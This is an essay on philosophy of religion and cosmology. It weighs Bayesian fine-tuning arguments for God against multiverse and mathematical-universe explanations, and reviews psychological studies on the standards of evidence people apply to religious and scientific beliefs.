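Since Swinburne gives God an even chance of making creatures like us, A and B add up to half of God's prior probability. He doesn't put numbers on the rest, so the ones here are invented. Suppose God's prior is 1 in 10. A and B then add up to 5%, or 2.5% each if God is equally likely to make one universe or many. Let C be 0.1% and D 0.001%. Fine-tuning raises the probability of God to 5 ÷ 5.101, or about 98%. If astronomers then proved that there is a multiverse, B and D would drop out, and the probability would be 2.5 ÷ 2.6, or about 96%. Swinburne also concludes that discovering a multiverse would make God only a little less probable.

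That conclusion depends heavily on where we start. The table keeps C and D the same and changes only the prior for God.

| Prior for God | After fine-tuning, if we rule out a multiverse | After fine-tuning, if we allow for a multiverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.98% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.05% |

Allowing for a multiverse divides the odds in favour of God by about a hundred in every row, because C is a hundred times as large as D. This barely changes the probability of God for someone who starts at 1 in 10, but for someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 it turns God from probable to improbable. With these figures and a multiverse allowed for, God is more likely than not only if the prior is above about 1 in 500. A theist and an atheist could therefore agree on every number except the prior, apply the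 same rule correctly and still reach opposite conclusions.

The probability that God would want creatures like us matters as much as the prior, because the formula multiplies them. Lowering that probability from one half to 1 in 1,000 would weaken the argument as much as making God 500 times less probable. Donahue (2024), in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, considers the objection that we have no idea how likely God would be to make a fine-tuned universe. Theists who explain suffering by saying that God's reasons are beyond us are particularly vulnerable to this objection. In *Sceptical theism undermines the fine-tuning argument. Mostly* (2024), Donahue argues that most of the arguments for their position also undercut the fine-tuning argument. A theist who can't guess why God lets children fall ill, but can guess what kind of universe God would make, is a selective sceptic. Swinburne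 avoids this charge because he thinks he can work out God's reasons in both cases.

Swinburne also counts the kind of intelligent life we have found as evidence for God. There might have been creatures who love to make others suffer and have no moral sense, or creatures who suffer intensely for thousands of years. He thinks there is no chance that God would create such beings, whereas a godless multiverse might well contain them. We have found only humans, the sort of creature he thinks God is most likely to make. But we have examined just one inhabited planet, and many people would say that some of the suffering on it is as pointless as anything Swinburne thinks God would prevent.

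Some defenders of the fine-tuning argument try to avoid prior probabilities and compare only how well each theory predicts the evidence. Swinburne says this must fail, because we would have no way to choose between theories that predict the evidence equally well. Ostrowick (2017), in a thesis at the University of Cape Town, concluded that we can't fix the priors Swinburne needs, even by appealing to simplicity.

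### Is God simple?

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a scathing review of Swinburne's book *Is There a God?* in 1996. According to *Richard Dawkins on the “simplicity” of God* (Why Evolution Is True, 2023), he returned to the subject after debating Swinburne and other believers in June 2023. Dawkins has long argued that a designer must be at least as complex, and so at least as improbable, as whatever it designed. He thinks a God who keeps track of every particle and hears everyone's prayers at once can't be simple and would need more explaining than the universe does.

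Theists reply that a complex thing is one with many parts that have to fit together, and that God has no parts. They can also say that a good explanation may itself need explaining. The builders of Ratzsch's Eiffel Tower on Mars would be far more complicated than the tower, but the astronaut should still believe in them. This is right, but she would believe in them partly because she knows that creatures can evolve, learn and build towers. Dawkins's argument is therefore more convincing as a reason to give God a low prior than as a proof that a designer can't explain anything. Whether it is a good reason depends on whether a mind could have no parts.

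Matthew Adelstein holds that one rule favours God over other universes. In *Theism Isn't So Crazy*, he set out a Bayesian case for God and described himself as agnostic, at about 50/50. In a later passage, which Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, Adelstein divides the world into minds, physical things and abstract objects, and defines theism as the hypothesis that mind exists without limit. He compares this with physics, where a theory of uniform laws is much better than one on which the laws break down in a single random patch of space.

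Alexander replies that a limit is a lack of ability, so removing limits means adding abilities. If removing limits made things simpler, engineers could start with an "aircraft without limits" and add a few restrictions to get a starship, while a biplane would take thousands of hours more work because it has more limits. His two-year-olds would also be greater artists than Michelangelo, because they limit the beauty of their drawings in many more ways.

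A reader objected that Alexander had confused describing a thing with building it. A sphere is simpler to describe than a small sphere, but that doesn't make the small one harder to build. In a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander conceded that he had explained this badly and proposed judging complexity by the length of a complete blueprint instead. A biplane's blueprint would be shorter than a starship's. A file that simulates a nematode worm's few hundred neurons takes a few hundred kilobytes, and one for a human brain would be enormously longer. On this measure, "mind without limits" is a short name for something very complicated, just as "Taj Mahal" is a short name for a building with many bricks.

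Adelstein answered that a theory with more in it can still be simpler. An infinite universe, for example, is a simpler idea than a universe exactly 10 quintillion metres across. He thinks a limit counts against a theory if it is arbitrary, or if the easiest way to state the theory is to give the unlimited version and then add an exception. The limit on a being who knows every fact but one has both problems. Alexander agreed that "every possible world exists" is simpler than "every possible world exists except one", but he denied that this shows an unlimited mind is simple. Such a mind can add numbers, for example, which takes some procedure that we would have to describe.

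The main disagreement is over whether thinking is one of the basic ingredients of reality. If it is, a theory can mention it in one word, and God may be a very economical hypothesis. Alexander replies that strokes, drugs and anaesthetics change or stop people's thinking in ways that neuroscientists can partly predict, and that brains would hardly build up thought neuron by neuron if it came ready-made. He allows that consciousness may be something more than physics, but he sees no reason why unlimited consciousness should know everything or be able to design a universe. Alexander's argument seems stronger, since everything we know about how thinking works comes from things with many parts. This doesn't prove that no other kind of mind could exist, but it is a good reason not to assume that one would be simple.

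Adelstein can fall back on the more modest claim that God's prior probability is at least 1 in 10,000, which is far more than many atheists allow. This follows if there is a 1% chance that some account of God's simplicity is right and God's prior would then be at least 1%. Alexander says the same reasoning would support magical gremlins who smooth over the conflict between quantum theory and relativity, as long as we add that they are perfectly simple and need no explanation.

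With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the probability that God exists would be about 5% in the table above, but Adelstein doesn't rely on fine-tuning alone. He lists about 30 features of the world that he thinks God explains. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if God exists as if he doesn't, would multiply the odds by about a thousand. Alexander answers that alien help would also explain dozens of things about Napoleon, such as his victories at Jena and Austerlitz and his escape from Elba, but these are mostly details of one fact, his extraordinary success. Likewise, Adelstein can't count life, minds and reason as three separate pieces of evidence if any universe in which people discuss God must contain all three.

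Complexity can also count against the multiverse, as Hossenfelder argued. Its defenders usually answer that only the laws have to be simple, however many universes they produce. That is reasonable, and it lets them ask theists for an equally complete statement of what God is. But they can't then dismiss God merely because an infinite mind contains so much.

### The inverse gambler's fallacy

Swinburne accepts that a multiverse would explain why we find ourselves in a fine-tuned universe, but some philosophers disagree. In 1987 Ian Hacking described a gambler who walks into a room, sees a pair of dice come up double six, and concludes that people have probably been rolling for a long time. Hacking called this the inverse gambler's fallacy. The roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six whether it was the first of the evening or the thousandth, so it is not evidence of other rolls.

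Roger White applied this to universes in 2000. Having many universes makes it more likely that *some* universe permits life but no more likely that *this* one does, and we know that this one does. Mangan quotes his illustration, in which White feels sick and someone suggests that Adam must have got drunk last night. Adam's drinking would make it more likely that somebody in the room feels sick, but White has no reason to suspect Adam, because he knows that he himself is the one who feels sick.

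Philip Goff is a prominent defender of the charge. In *The Lottery Fallacy, Fine-Tuning, and the Multiverse* (2021), published in Conscience and Consciousness, he says that our evidence is that our own universe is fine-tuned, and that the existence of a huge number of others doesn't explain this. In *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?* (2024), he argues that the combination of eternal inflation and string theory supports his view, because if our region could have ended up with different constants, it was a matter of luck that this particular universe suits life.

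The usual answer, that the gambler could have seen any roll whereas nobody can observe a universe without life, isn't enough by itself. Suppose the casino switches off the lights unless the dice show a double six. The gambler can then see only double sixes, but seeing one still gives him no reason to believe there were earlier rolls. He does have a reason if he waits in another room and the casino calls him in as soon as someone rolls a double six. The chance of at least one double six is about 64% in 36 rolls and about 3% in a single roll, so the call is about 23 times as probable with 36 rolls as with one.

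So we need to know which gambler we resemble. White thinks this universe might have been lifeless, and that we could not have existed in another. Mangan replies that "this universe" is only what people call whichever universe produced them. He imagines a huge number of slot machines, any of which can release a genie if its reels spell GENIE. Every genie will call its own machine "this machine" and find that it won, however unlikely any one machine was to win. White could answer that a genie who could only have come from one particular machine still had very little chance of existing.

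Philosophers have proposed several rules for reasoning about evidence that concerns one's own place in the world. In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell found that the leading rules all treat life in our universe as evidence for a multiverse, at least in an idealised setting. They also proved that any rule meeting a few reasonable conditions does the same.

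Different rules can agree that our existence favours many universes over one. Suppose each universe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an observer, and we want to know whether there is one universe or 1,000. One rule uses the probability that there is any observer at all. This is 0.1% with one universe and 63% with 1,000, so our existence favours 1,000 universes by a factor of 632. Under another rule, you are more likely to exist the more observers there are. The expected number of observers is 0.001 with one universe and 1 with 1,000, which gives a factor of 1,000. But anyone who uses the second rule has to respond to Adelstein, who also uses it and argues that his own existence favours a God who would create as many people as possible.

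Friederich (2018) takes a middle position. He examined two similar puzzles in which it seems right to infer many cases from one, and found that in both we have independent evidence that the other cases exist. He thinks the fallacy charge makes sense where such evidence is missing. The inference to other universes would then depend on the strength of the independent evidence for inflation and string theory, and physicists have much more evidence for inflation.

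If Goff is right, fine-tuning gives us no more reason to believe in a multiverse than in a single lucky universe, which makes Swinburne's case much stronger. But Goff doesn't accept Swinburne's conclusion. In *Did the universe design itself?* (2018), he calls both God and the multiverse extravagant, and suggests that a kind of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the physical world, explains fine-tuning more economically.

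### Tegmark's mathematical universe

Alexander believes a much larger multiverse removes most of the need for God. The cosmologist Max Tegmark proposed that all possible mathematical objects exist and that our universe is one of them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, Alexander compares this idea to Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules for switching squares on a grid on and off can produce elaborate patterns. The patterns follow from the rules even if nobody ever plays the game. If some set of rules leads to a thinking being, then on Tegmark's view that being exists and has experiences.

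Alexander says this answers five arguments for God. There is something rather than nothing because mathematical objects have to exist. The universe needs no first cause because a mathematical object can start in any state. The physical constants suit life because only objects that suit life contain anyone to notice. Simple laws can produce living things without a designer. We can understand the laws because simpler objects get more weight when we estimate which one we are in.

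He needs that last assumption because a random choice from infinitely many things can't give each an equal chance. The chances have to shrink so that they add up to 1, for example 1/2 for the simplest universe, 1/4 for the next, 1/8 for the one after that, and so on.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* includes a reply from the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga about Boltzmann brains. Given enough time, particles moving at random will occasionally form a working brain. Such a brain has jumbled or false experiences and soon falls apart. Climenhaga thinks that most observers in Tegmark's multiverse would be Boltzmann brains, because almost all universes are unsuitable for ordinary life, and that our orderly experiences are therefore evidence for God.

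Alexander answered with figures that he called "extremely made up". If a universe like ours produces one such brain every 10⁵⁰⁰ years, the chance that it has produced one in the 10¹⁰ years so far is about 1 in 10⁴⁹⁰. If 1 universe in 10²²⁹ permits life and has 10 billion ordinary observers, ordinary observers outnumber the brains by a factor of about 10²⁷¹. The brains become as numerous as ordinary observers only if we also count an endless future after the stars have gone, and such a future is a problem for a single universe too.

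Adelstein thinks that Tegmark's view would leave us no reason to expect the future to be like the past. The set of all mathematical objects includes infinitely many worlds that match ours until now and turn to jelly a second later. Mathematicians say that two infinite sets have the same size if their members can be paired off, and by that measure as many worlds turn to jelly as don't. He called Alexander's shrinking chances an "epicycle", meaning an arbitrary repair.

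In reply, Alexander asked readers to think of ten records, such as being the tallest or the richest person in the world. If there are infinitely many worlds and we count as Adelstein does, each of us has an even chance of holding each record, so only about 1 person in 1,000 should hold none of the ten. In fact, practically everyone holds none. So anyone who believes in infinitely many people, as Adelstein does, has to give some possibilities more weight than others. Readers on Astral Codex Ten added that mathematicians don't use pairing to work out proportions. They can pair the multiples of a billion with all the other whole numbers, but that doesn't give a whole number an even chance of being a multiple of a billion.

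Alexander admits he can't say objectively what makes one universe simpler than another. The length of a description depends on the language, and someone could invent a language in which the digit 1 stands for the whole world of Harry Potter. His weights are therefore no better justified than Swinburne's prior for God. He does try to apply the same test to both, since he says theists have just as much trouble defining God.

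Other readers complained that Alexander had given no evidence for Tegmark's hypothesis. He replied that he doesn't need any, because a proof of God fails if something else could explain the same facts. That reply works against a proof, but Swinburne claims only that God is probable, and a rival explanation weakens his case only to the extent that the rival is probable. Swinburne also rejected Tegmark's proposal. He thinks we can have reason to believe in unobserved things only if they explain what we observe or have some causal connection with it, and Tegmark's other universes have no effect on ours.

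### God and the multiverse together

A theist can also believe in many universes, as the physicist Don Page does. Swinburne thinks God would have some reason to make them, since variety is good and even a lifeless universe can be beautiful. Other theists use the multiverse to answer an old problem. If God is perfect, he should make the best possible world, but adding one more good life would seem to improve any world. Some philosophers reply that God made every universe worth making, and that nothing could improve the whole collection.

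Donahue (2025), in *Does science undermine the theistic multiverse?*, asks whether a multiverse proposed by physicists could be the one God made. But the physical theories include bad universes. If space is infinite, matter fills it fairly evenly, and there are only finitely many ways to arrange matter in a given region, then every possible arrangement exists somewhere. One of them is a lone brain that forms by chance in empty space, suffers unimaginable torment for ten billion years and disappears. A good God would not have made that, so evidence for such a multiverse is evidence against the theist's version.

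A theist could say that science describes only what happens when God doesn't interfere. Donahue rejects this because it would also make the claim that the earth is less than 10,000 years old compatible with geology. He thinks the only solution is to change the physical theories so that the horrors never happen. This solution relies on Molinism, the doctrine that God knows what every free creature would do in any circumstances. Donahue says that if Molinism makes sense, the conflict is only superficial, and that otherwise a theist who believes in this kind of multiverse can't accept the physicists' kind.

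This affects Swinburne's calculation. He gives no chance to God's creating creatures who suffer pointlessly, and says that God would stop them from evolving if necessary. So A in his formula covers only multiverses without such creatures. Suppose physicists found strong evidence for a multiverse that seems to leave nothing out, and the evidence fitted only 1 in 100 of the multiverses God might make. With the invented figures, the probability of God would then be 20% instead of 96%. A theist could insist that God removed the horrors somewhere out of sight, but Adelstein considered laws that hold everywhere except in certain places a mark of a bad theory. The theist would have to argue that the exceptions are not arbitrary, because a good God would make exactly those.

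Pittard's *The Skeptical Challenge of the Theistic Multiverse* (2023) raises a different difficulty. If God makes every universe that is good on the whole, he may make many whose inhabitants are radically mistaken about almost everything. Such universes could be at least as common as the rest, and a theist would then have no good reason to think that she isn't radically mistaken herself. Swinburne makes a very similar objection to inflation, which he thinks may produce many more Boltzmann brains than people like us. One of the more promising replies Pittard considers is that God wants true friendship with his creatures and so would not create deceived ones. Physicists have no equivalent reply and need to show that Boltzmann brains are rare, which they can't do without solving the measure problem.

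## The view that religion and speculation call for different kinds of assent

Worrall and Swinburne reach opposite conclusions about God, but both treat God's existence as a factual claim and ask how well the evidence supports it, as they would with quarks or other universes. Other writers think this comparison is mistaken whatever the evidence shows, because accepting a religion is a different kind of assent from taking up a speculative theory. If they are right, we may hold the two to different standards, just as we judge a wedding vow and a weather forecast differently.

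### Gould's two subjects

Worrall rejected Stephen Jay Gould's attempt to keep the peace between science and religion, which Gould set out in a 1997 essay, *Nonoverlapping Magisteria*. The year before, Pope John Paul II had said that evolution was more than a hypothesis, and Gould asked why Catholics and biologists ever needed to quarrel. He thought science and religion each had a magisterium, the Catholic term for an authority to teach, with science responsible for facts and religion for moral meaning and value.

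On this view, it is fair to demand evidence for other universes but not for religious teachings. Whether other universes exist is a question of fact, while a teaching such as that we should forgive our enemies is not something people expect an experiment to show.

But Gould's rule also limits what believers can say. In *Rocks of Ages* (1999) he said it forbids them to claim that God intervenes in nature in ways known only through revelation, so a Christian who believes that Jesus rose from the dead is breaking it. In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen objects that most religions make claims about the world, and that trying to follow Gould's rule rigorously would change many religions beyond recognition.

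Gould's division also leaves no place for factual questions that science can't settle, and those are the ones people accuse each other of treating unequally. Whether there are other universes is a question of fact, and so is whether somebody made ours. If Hossenfelder is right, science can't answer either.

### James and the choices that won't wait

The American philosopher William James defended belief without sufficient evidence in *The Will to Believe*, a lecture he gave in 1896 partly in answer to Clifford. He agreed that we should usually wait for evidence, but thought that some choices can't be postponed. A choice between two hypotheses is *live* if both have some appeal for the person choosing, *forced* if there is no way to avoid it, and *momentous* if a lot depends on it and the chance may not come again. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one isn't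 forced, because you can stay at home. An invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole is momentous. James said that when a choice has all three features and evidence can't settle it, we are entitled to decide by our hopes and feelings.

James thought that religion is a choice of this kind for many people. Someone who waits for proof avoids a mistake if religion is false, but if it is true he misses the good in it just as surely as someone who rejects it. James compared Clifford, who cared so much about avoiding error, to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle for ever rather than risk a wound. He also suggested that some evidence may come only to people who trust first, just as a man who demands proof of everything his companions say will never find out how friendly they could have been.

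James treated physics differently. He argued that having a theory of X-rays makes no difference to most of us, so we lose nothing by suspending judgement and should do so. A chemist may find a hypothesis attractive enough to spend a year testing it, but if the tests are inconclusive he has only lost some time. James offers a direct defence of a person who believes in God without sufficient evidence but refuses to believe in other universes on the same terms, because for almost everybody the choice whether to believe in a multiverse is neither forced nor momentous.

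James lets us decide by our feelings only when evidence can't settle the question, so his argument is no use against a critic like Fishman, who thinks the evidence counts against God. Evidence can also fall short of settling a question and still make one answer nine times as likely as the other. James doesn't explain why we should then be free to choose the less likely one on the basis of our feelings.

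The choice between belief and disbelief is also less forced than James supposed. You must either go to church on Sunday or not, but you can think there is a 30% chance that a religion is true without believing or disbelieving it. Someone who thinks this can still pray, join in, and make the friendly advances that James thought might be rewarded. This is roughly what Schellenberg recommends when he says someone can accept a religion without believing it.

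Whether a hypothesis is live also depends on where a person grew up. James told his audience that belief in the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect, was dead for them but would be live for an Arab. His rule therefore lets people in each place believe whatever their surroundings have made attractive. That may be a good reason to tolerate one another's religions, but it doesn't help anyone find out which religion is true.

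### Van Leeuwen's two attitudes

Van Leeuwen thinks religion and science differ in how people hold their ideas, whatever the ideas are about. Two people can take different attitudes to the same idea, as when Bob believes that coffee is acidic and Jennifer only hypothesizes that it is. Van Leeuwen argues that "belief" covers at least two attitudes, much as "jade" covers two minerals. A woman who missed the news in April 2013 might believe that Margaret Thatcher is alive, and a devout Christian believes that Jesus is alive. She takes her belief as a plain matter of fact and would drop it if she read an obituary. Van Leeuwen calls this attitude factual belief. The Christian regards what he believes with reverence, and it is part of his identity. Van Leeuwen calls this religious credence.

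Factual beliefs, on his account, have three marks:

- They guide what we do wherever they are relevant. In one experiment, adults and children pretended that a lump of Playdough was a cookie. When an adult really bit it, the children were surprised, so they had known all along that it was Playdough.
- They supply the background for our other thoughts. If you imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat, you imagine it sinking, because you believe that marble sinks. But imagining this doesn't make you believe that the statue is at the bottom of the sea.
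- Contrary evidence tends to put an end to them. If you think the water cooler is full and then see that it is empty, you change your mind.

Van Leeuwen says that religious credences generally lack these marks. People act on them mostly in religious settings, feel that acting on them is virtuous, add to them freely, and defer to special authorities about them. Anthropologists who studied the Vezo of Madagascar found that they believe in the power of their ancestors when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but in other contexts think of death as the complete end of a person. Religious specialists among the Kwaio make up new details about their ancestors as they go along, whereas people don't make up what is in their cupboards. A study of people leaving cults found that a conflict of values set off the last stage of doubt in 71% of cases, for example when a member decided that the guru had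 behaved immorally.

The cult example is weaker than it looks, because bad behaviour by a man who claims to be holy is evidence against his claim. The people who left may therefore have been responding to evidence. Van Leeuwen himself describes the two attitudes as clusters, with stragglers and mixed cases in between, rather than as rigidly divided.

One of Van Leeuwen's examples counts against using his theory to protect religion. A history student who misread a textbook might factually believe that Mao's policies caused no famine, while a committed Maoist might hold the same idea as a religious credence. Van Leeuwen suspects that much ideology works like this, including denials of global warming. If holding a claim as a religious credence excused the Christian from answering the evidence, it would also excuse the Maoist.

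### Working on a theory without accepting it

Physicists can also say that their attitude to a speculation is weaker than belief. Van Leeuwen puts hypotheses in the same broad family as make-believe, because both guide people in one setting but may not outside it. A scientist can set her hypothesis aside when she leaves the laboratory, as an actor can set aside his part after a play.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan explained when scientists can reasonably work on a theory they don't accept. He thought they should accept the theories that have solved the most problems, but may pursue those that are currently solving problems fastest. In the early seventeenth century, Galileo's physics explained far less than Aristotle's did, but it had quickly solved some problems that the Aristotelians couldn't. A scientist could reasonably work on it before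 there was enough reason to accept it. Laudan even allowed that one person might work on two theories that contradict each other.

Working on unlikely theories makes most sense when many people share the work. Suppose a hundred physicists each work on a different theory, and each theory independently has a 2% chance of success. Each physicist should expect to fail, but there is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed. Religious people can't easily divide the work this way, since a believer gains little if someone else probably has the right creed.

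Some physicists go well beyond pursuing the multiverse idea. Rees and Linde talked of betting lives on it, and people don't stake lives on an idea they take seriously only in the laboratory. Laudan's distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it can be used to defend a physicist who says "this is worth ten years' work", but not one who says "this is how the world is" on the same grounds.

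His rule for pursuit applies to religion as well. Under it, researchers should stop running trials of prayer if, as Andrade and Radhakrishnan concluded, the trials have made no progress. String theorists would also have a reason to leave their field if they stopped solving problems. A sceptic can use this rule to make a respectable case that speculative physics deserves research and the study of God does not, as long as she compares their records and doesn't merely point out that one is called science.

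### How much evidence people ask for

Psychologists have studied whether people treat the two subjects differently. In *Religious People Endorse Different Standards of Evidence*, McPhetres and Zuckerman found that religious people ask for fewer repetitions of a result when it is credited to prayer. Each of their three studies used a different story. In one, a group tried to cure the sick with either a new medicine or prayer, and one patient had already recovered. The other two, about predicting coin tosses and identifying the guilty suspect in a crime, had similar results.

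*Religiosity Predicts Evidentiary Standards* repeated the story about the sick and added a question. Some participants were asked how many more patients would have to recover before they could be sure that the treatment worked, and others how many would have to *stay ill* before they could be sure that it didn't. Lobato (2024) reprinted the full study in a doctoral thesis, *The Role of Prejudice in Understanding Epistemically Unwarranted Beliefs*. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 847 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. After they removed incomplete and suspect answers, 703 people remained, of whom 307 called themselves religious. Each person read one version of the story and answered one question, on a 12-step scale from one patient to 100 or more. The figures below are average positions on that scale, not numbers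 of patients.

| Participants | Recoveries needed to confirm medicine | Recoveries needed to confirm prayer | Failures needed to reject medicine | Failures needed to reject prayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 8.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Nonreligious | 9.5 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

The two groups gave similar answers about medicine but nearly opposite answers about prayer. Religious people needed few recoveries to accept it and many failures to reject it, while nonreligious people needed many recoveries and few failures. The team reported that each of the main differences accounted for only 2% to 4% of the variation, but that variation includes the spread of answers across all eight groups. The averages imply quite large gaps. Religious people's answers about confirming prayer and confirming medicine differed by about one standard deviation, and the two groups' answers about confirming prayer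 differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. Nonreligious people's answers about rejecting prayer and rejecting medicine differed by about 0.6 standard deviations.

Lobato's team suggested that both groups might handle evidence in the same way but start from different priors, though it had not tested this. Simple arithmetic shows that this could produce the mirror image. Suppose each recovery doubles the odds that prayer works, each failure halves them, and "sure" means 99%. A believer who starts at 90% needs 4 recoveries to be sure that prayer works, or 10 failures to be sure that it doesn't. A doubter who starts at 10% and follows the same rule needs 10 recoveries or 4 failures.

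Unexpectedly, nonreligious people needed fewer recoveries to confirm prayer than to confirm medicine, as if they thought prayer more likely to work. The difference was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when Lobato's team used a method better suited to uneven data. The team wondered whether nonreligious people had absorbed some respect for religion from the surrounding culture, or had once been religious themselves. These answers give no sign that nonreligious people demand more proof of prayer than of medicine, though van Inwagen's Difference Thesis might lead us to expect them to. They do stand out in how quickly they give up on prayer when it fails.

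PsyPost reported that the study indicated religious people also need less evidence than nonreligious people to believe a *scientific* claim. The averages lean that way, at 8.4 against 9.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lobato told the site that the results don't show that either group has better standards. Being ready to believe saves time in ordinary life, and being sceptical protects people from claims that could hurt them.

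The studies also asked when people would be *certain* of a claim, not how probable they thought it was. A cautious person might think a claim likely after five recoveries but want a hundred before being certain. Readiness to settle on an answer isn't peculiar to religion. In *Believers in pseudoscience present lower evidential criteria*, people with more pseudoscientific beliefs collected fewer results before settling on a hypothesis, in tasks unrelated to religion.

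### The reasons people give

In *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science*, Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo (2023) investigated why people hold such beliefs. They ran three studies with 707 people, all from the 12 American states with the highest proportion of evangelical Christians. In one, 371 people rated 19 possible reasons for accepting a claim on a four-point scale. They rated scientific evidence and consensus 0.44 points lower for religion than for science, moral reasons 0.58 higher, and gut feelings 0.48 higher. Reasons such as "it explains a lot" scored the same for both. This is a difficulty for the view that religion doesn't aim to explain things, because these people apparently think explanation is as good a reason in religion as in science.

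Other participants in the same study said what a priest and a scientist would think of the reasons. The gaps were much bigger, at 1.5 points for scientific reasons and 2.3 for religious ones such as scripture. People seem to imagine that priests and scientists are further apart than they are themselves.

Religious and scientific beliefs might seem different only because people are surer of the scientific ones. To check, Metz and colleagues asked 118 people about one religious and one scientific belief that they held roughly equally strongly, such as "Prayer works" and "The Moon causes tides". The religious beliefs mattered more to them, by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. People were also less willing to revise the religious beliefs and less inclined to see them as objectively right or wrong, by about 0.6 points each. One of the two analyses still found a gap in confidence, so the matching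 may not have worked. In the last study, of 218 people, confidence did match, and the same differences appeared.

The last study also found that the kind of assent doesn't depend only on whether the subject is God or nature. Some participants held beliefs that go against the scientific consensus on things like vaccines, evolution and climate change. They were about a point less willing to revise these than other participants were to revise beliefs that agree with the consensus, and they relied more on religious reasons. Only 41 people chose such a belief, so this part of the result is shaky, but it agrees with Van Leeuwen's remark about the Maoist. People who denied religious claims, saying for instance that there is no God, held their view more like a view about science. It mattered less to them and they were readier to change it.

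In *Explaining the Existential*, Davoodi and Lombrozo asked 1,647 people across three studies about where the universe came from, why there is suffering and what happens after death. They used answers written by other people, keeping only those that at least three-quarters of a separate panel had classed as scientific or as religious. Participants gave scientific answers more credit for things like evidence and logic, and religious answers more credit for comfort, morality and social ties. When asked to give an answer with good evidence behind it, people more often gave a scientific one, and when asked for one that would do emotional or moral good, they more often gave a religious one. This fits the idea that scientific and religious answers serve different purposes for people. But a believer may value her religion for its comfort and also think it is true, and it is hard to see how heaven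 could comfort someone who saw no chance of going there.

People also judge each other by these norms. Gill and Lombrozo (2023), in *Seeking evidence and explanation signals religious and scientific commitments*, told stories to 801 people. In one, a woman called Jen learns about the Shroud of Turin, a cloth that may have wrapped the body of Jesus, and decides whether to look for more evidence. Participants thought characters who looked further were more committed to science and truth, and more trustworthy. They thought characters who didn't were more committed to religion, but only when the claim had religious content. In the first experiment, more than half of the 97 participants reported no religious practice, so these judgements may partly reflect outsiders' ideas of what faith requires.

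Gill and Lombrozo compare religious faith with trust in a spouse. A man who hired a detective to follow his wife would insult her and perhaps damage the marriage, even if the detective found nothing. This is a good reason not to look for evidence, though it doesn't apply in physics, because studying the universe doesn't insult anyone or damage a relationship. But the husband is entitled to his trust because he has known his wife for years, and he has no doubt that she exists. If he came home and found her with someone else, loyalty wouldn't require him to disbelieve what he saw. So even if faith is a reason to stop searching for evidence, it can't be a reason to ignore evidence that turns up.

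People often accept both scientific and religious claims on someone else's word, rather than on evidence or feeling. In *Epistemic Similarities Between Students' Scientific and Supernatural Beliefs*, Shtulman questioned 140 American undergraduates, about half of them at Harvard, on six scientific things, such as electrons and black holes, and twelve supernatural ones, such as angels and karma. They were much more confident about the scientific ones, with a gap of 1.4 standard deviations, but their reasons differed less. They cited evidence for 29% of their scientific beliefs and 13% of their supernatural ones, a gap of about half a standard deviation. For both kinds, they most often relied on someone else's word. One student believed in black holes because he trusted his physics teacher, and another believed in hell because it is in the Bible.

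When asked what would change their minds, participants said that nothing could for 30% of the supernatural beliefs and 21% of the scientific ones. Their confidence correlated with how many people they thought agreed with them, but not with whether they could cite any evidence.

Relying on a teacher is not irrational, and most of us have no other reason to believe in electrons. The physics teacher's word has more support than the student could describe, because it traces back to experiments that other people have checked. Fales and Alston argued about whether the same is true of scripture. So the students' reasons may look alike while the support behind them differs greatly. But a student who mocks a believer for taking things on authority usually takes things on authority too.

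### What a difference in attitude can justify

These findings describe how people think, but showing how people *should* think requires a further argument. Religious people may hold their beliefs in a special way that evidence hardly affects, and that could be either a sensible response to a special subject or a bad habit. Van Leeuwen says that whether an idea is true depends on its content and on the world, not on the attitude someone takes to it, and that religious credences can be true and factual beliefs can be false. So saying "I hold this as an article of faith" doesn't answer the question "Is it true?"

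Some religious people don't claim that their doctrines are factually true, and it would be silly to ask them for evidence. But many do make that claim. In the last of the three studies by Metz and colleagues, 55% of the 218 people picked "There is a God" from ten statements about religion as the one they believed most strongly. Two believers may say the same creed every Sunday, one reporting what she thinks happened and the other expressing a hope, and only the first can be criticised for having too little evidence.

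A difference in what people stand to lose is a better defence of unequal treatment. Suppose acting on a claim gains you G if the claim is true and loses you L if it is false. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability that the claim is true is more than

L ÷ (G + L)

Suppose a sick woman thinks there is a 5% chance that prayer cures people. Praying while on her medicine would take a few minutes and might save her life. If L is 1 and G is 99, the threshold is 1%, so she should pray. Relying on prayer alone might kill her, and would spare her only the bother of taking pills. If L is 99 and G is 1, the threshold is 99%, so she shouldn't give up her medicine. Both decisions are sensible at the same 5% probability.

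Someone who gives a 10% probability to the multiverse and 10% to Christianity may reasonably spend her evenings on cosmology and decline to become a nun. She loses little if the cosmology is wrong, but would have given up a great deal if she became a nun and Christianity were false. Another person with the same probabilities might find that going to church makes him kinder and less lonely whether or not there is a God, while the multiverse makes no difference to him. Neither is a selective sceptic, though the first would become one if she treated the sacrifices of being a nun as a reason to think Christianity is false.

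The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal let G be infinite in his wager, arguing that an eternity in heaven is worth any finite stake. The threshold then falls to zero, and any chance at all that Christianity is true is enough. The problem is that the threshold also falls to zero for every other religion that promises an eternal reward, and a person can't follow all of them. James thought the wager could not persuade anyone for whom the religion wasn't already a live possibility.

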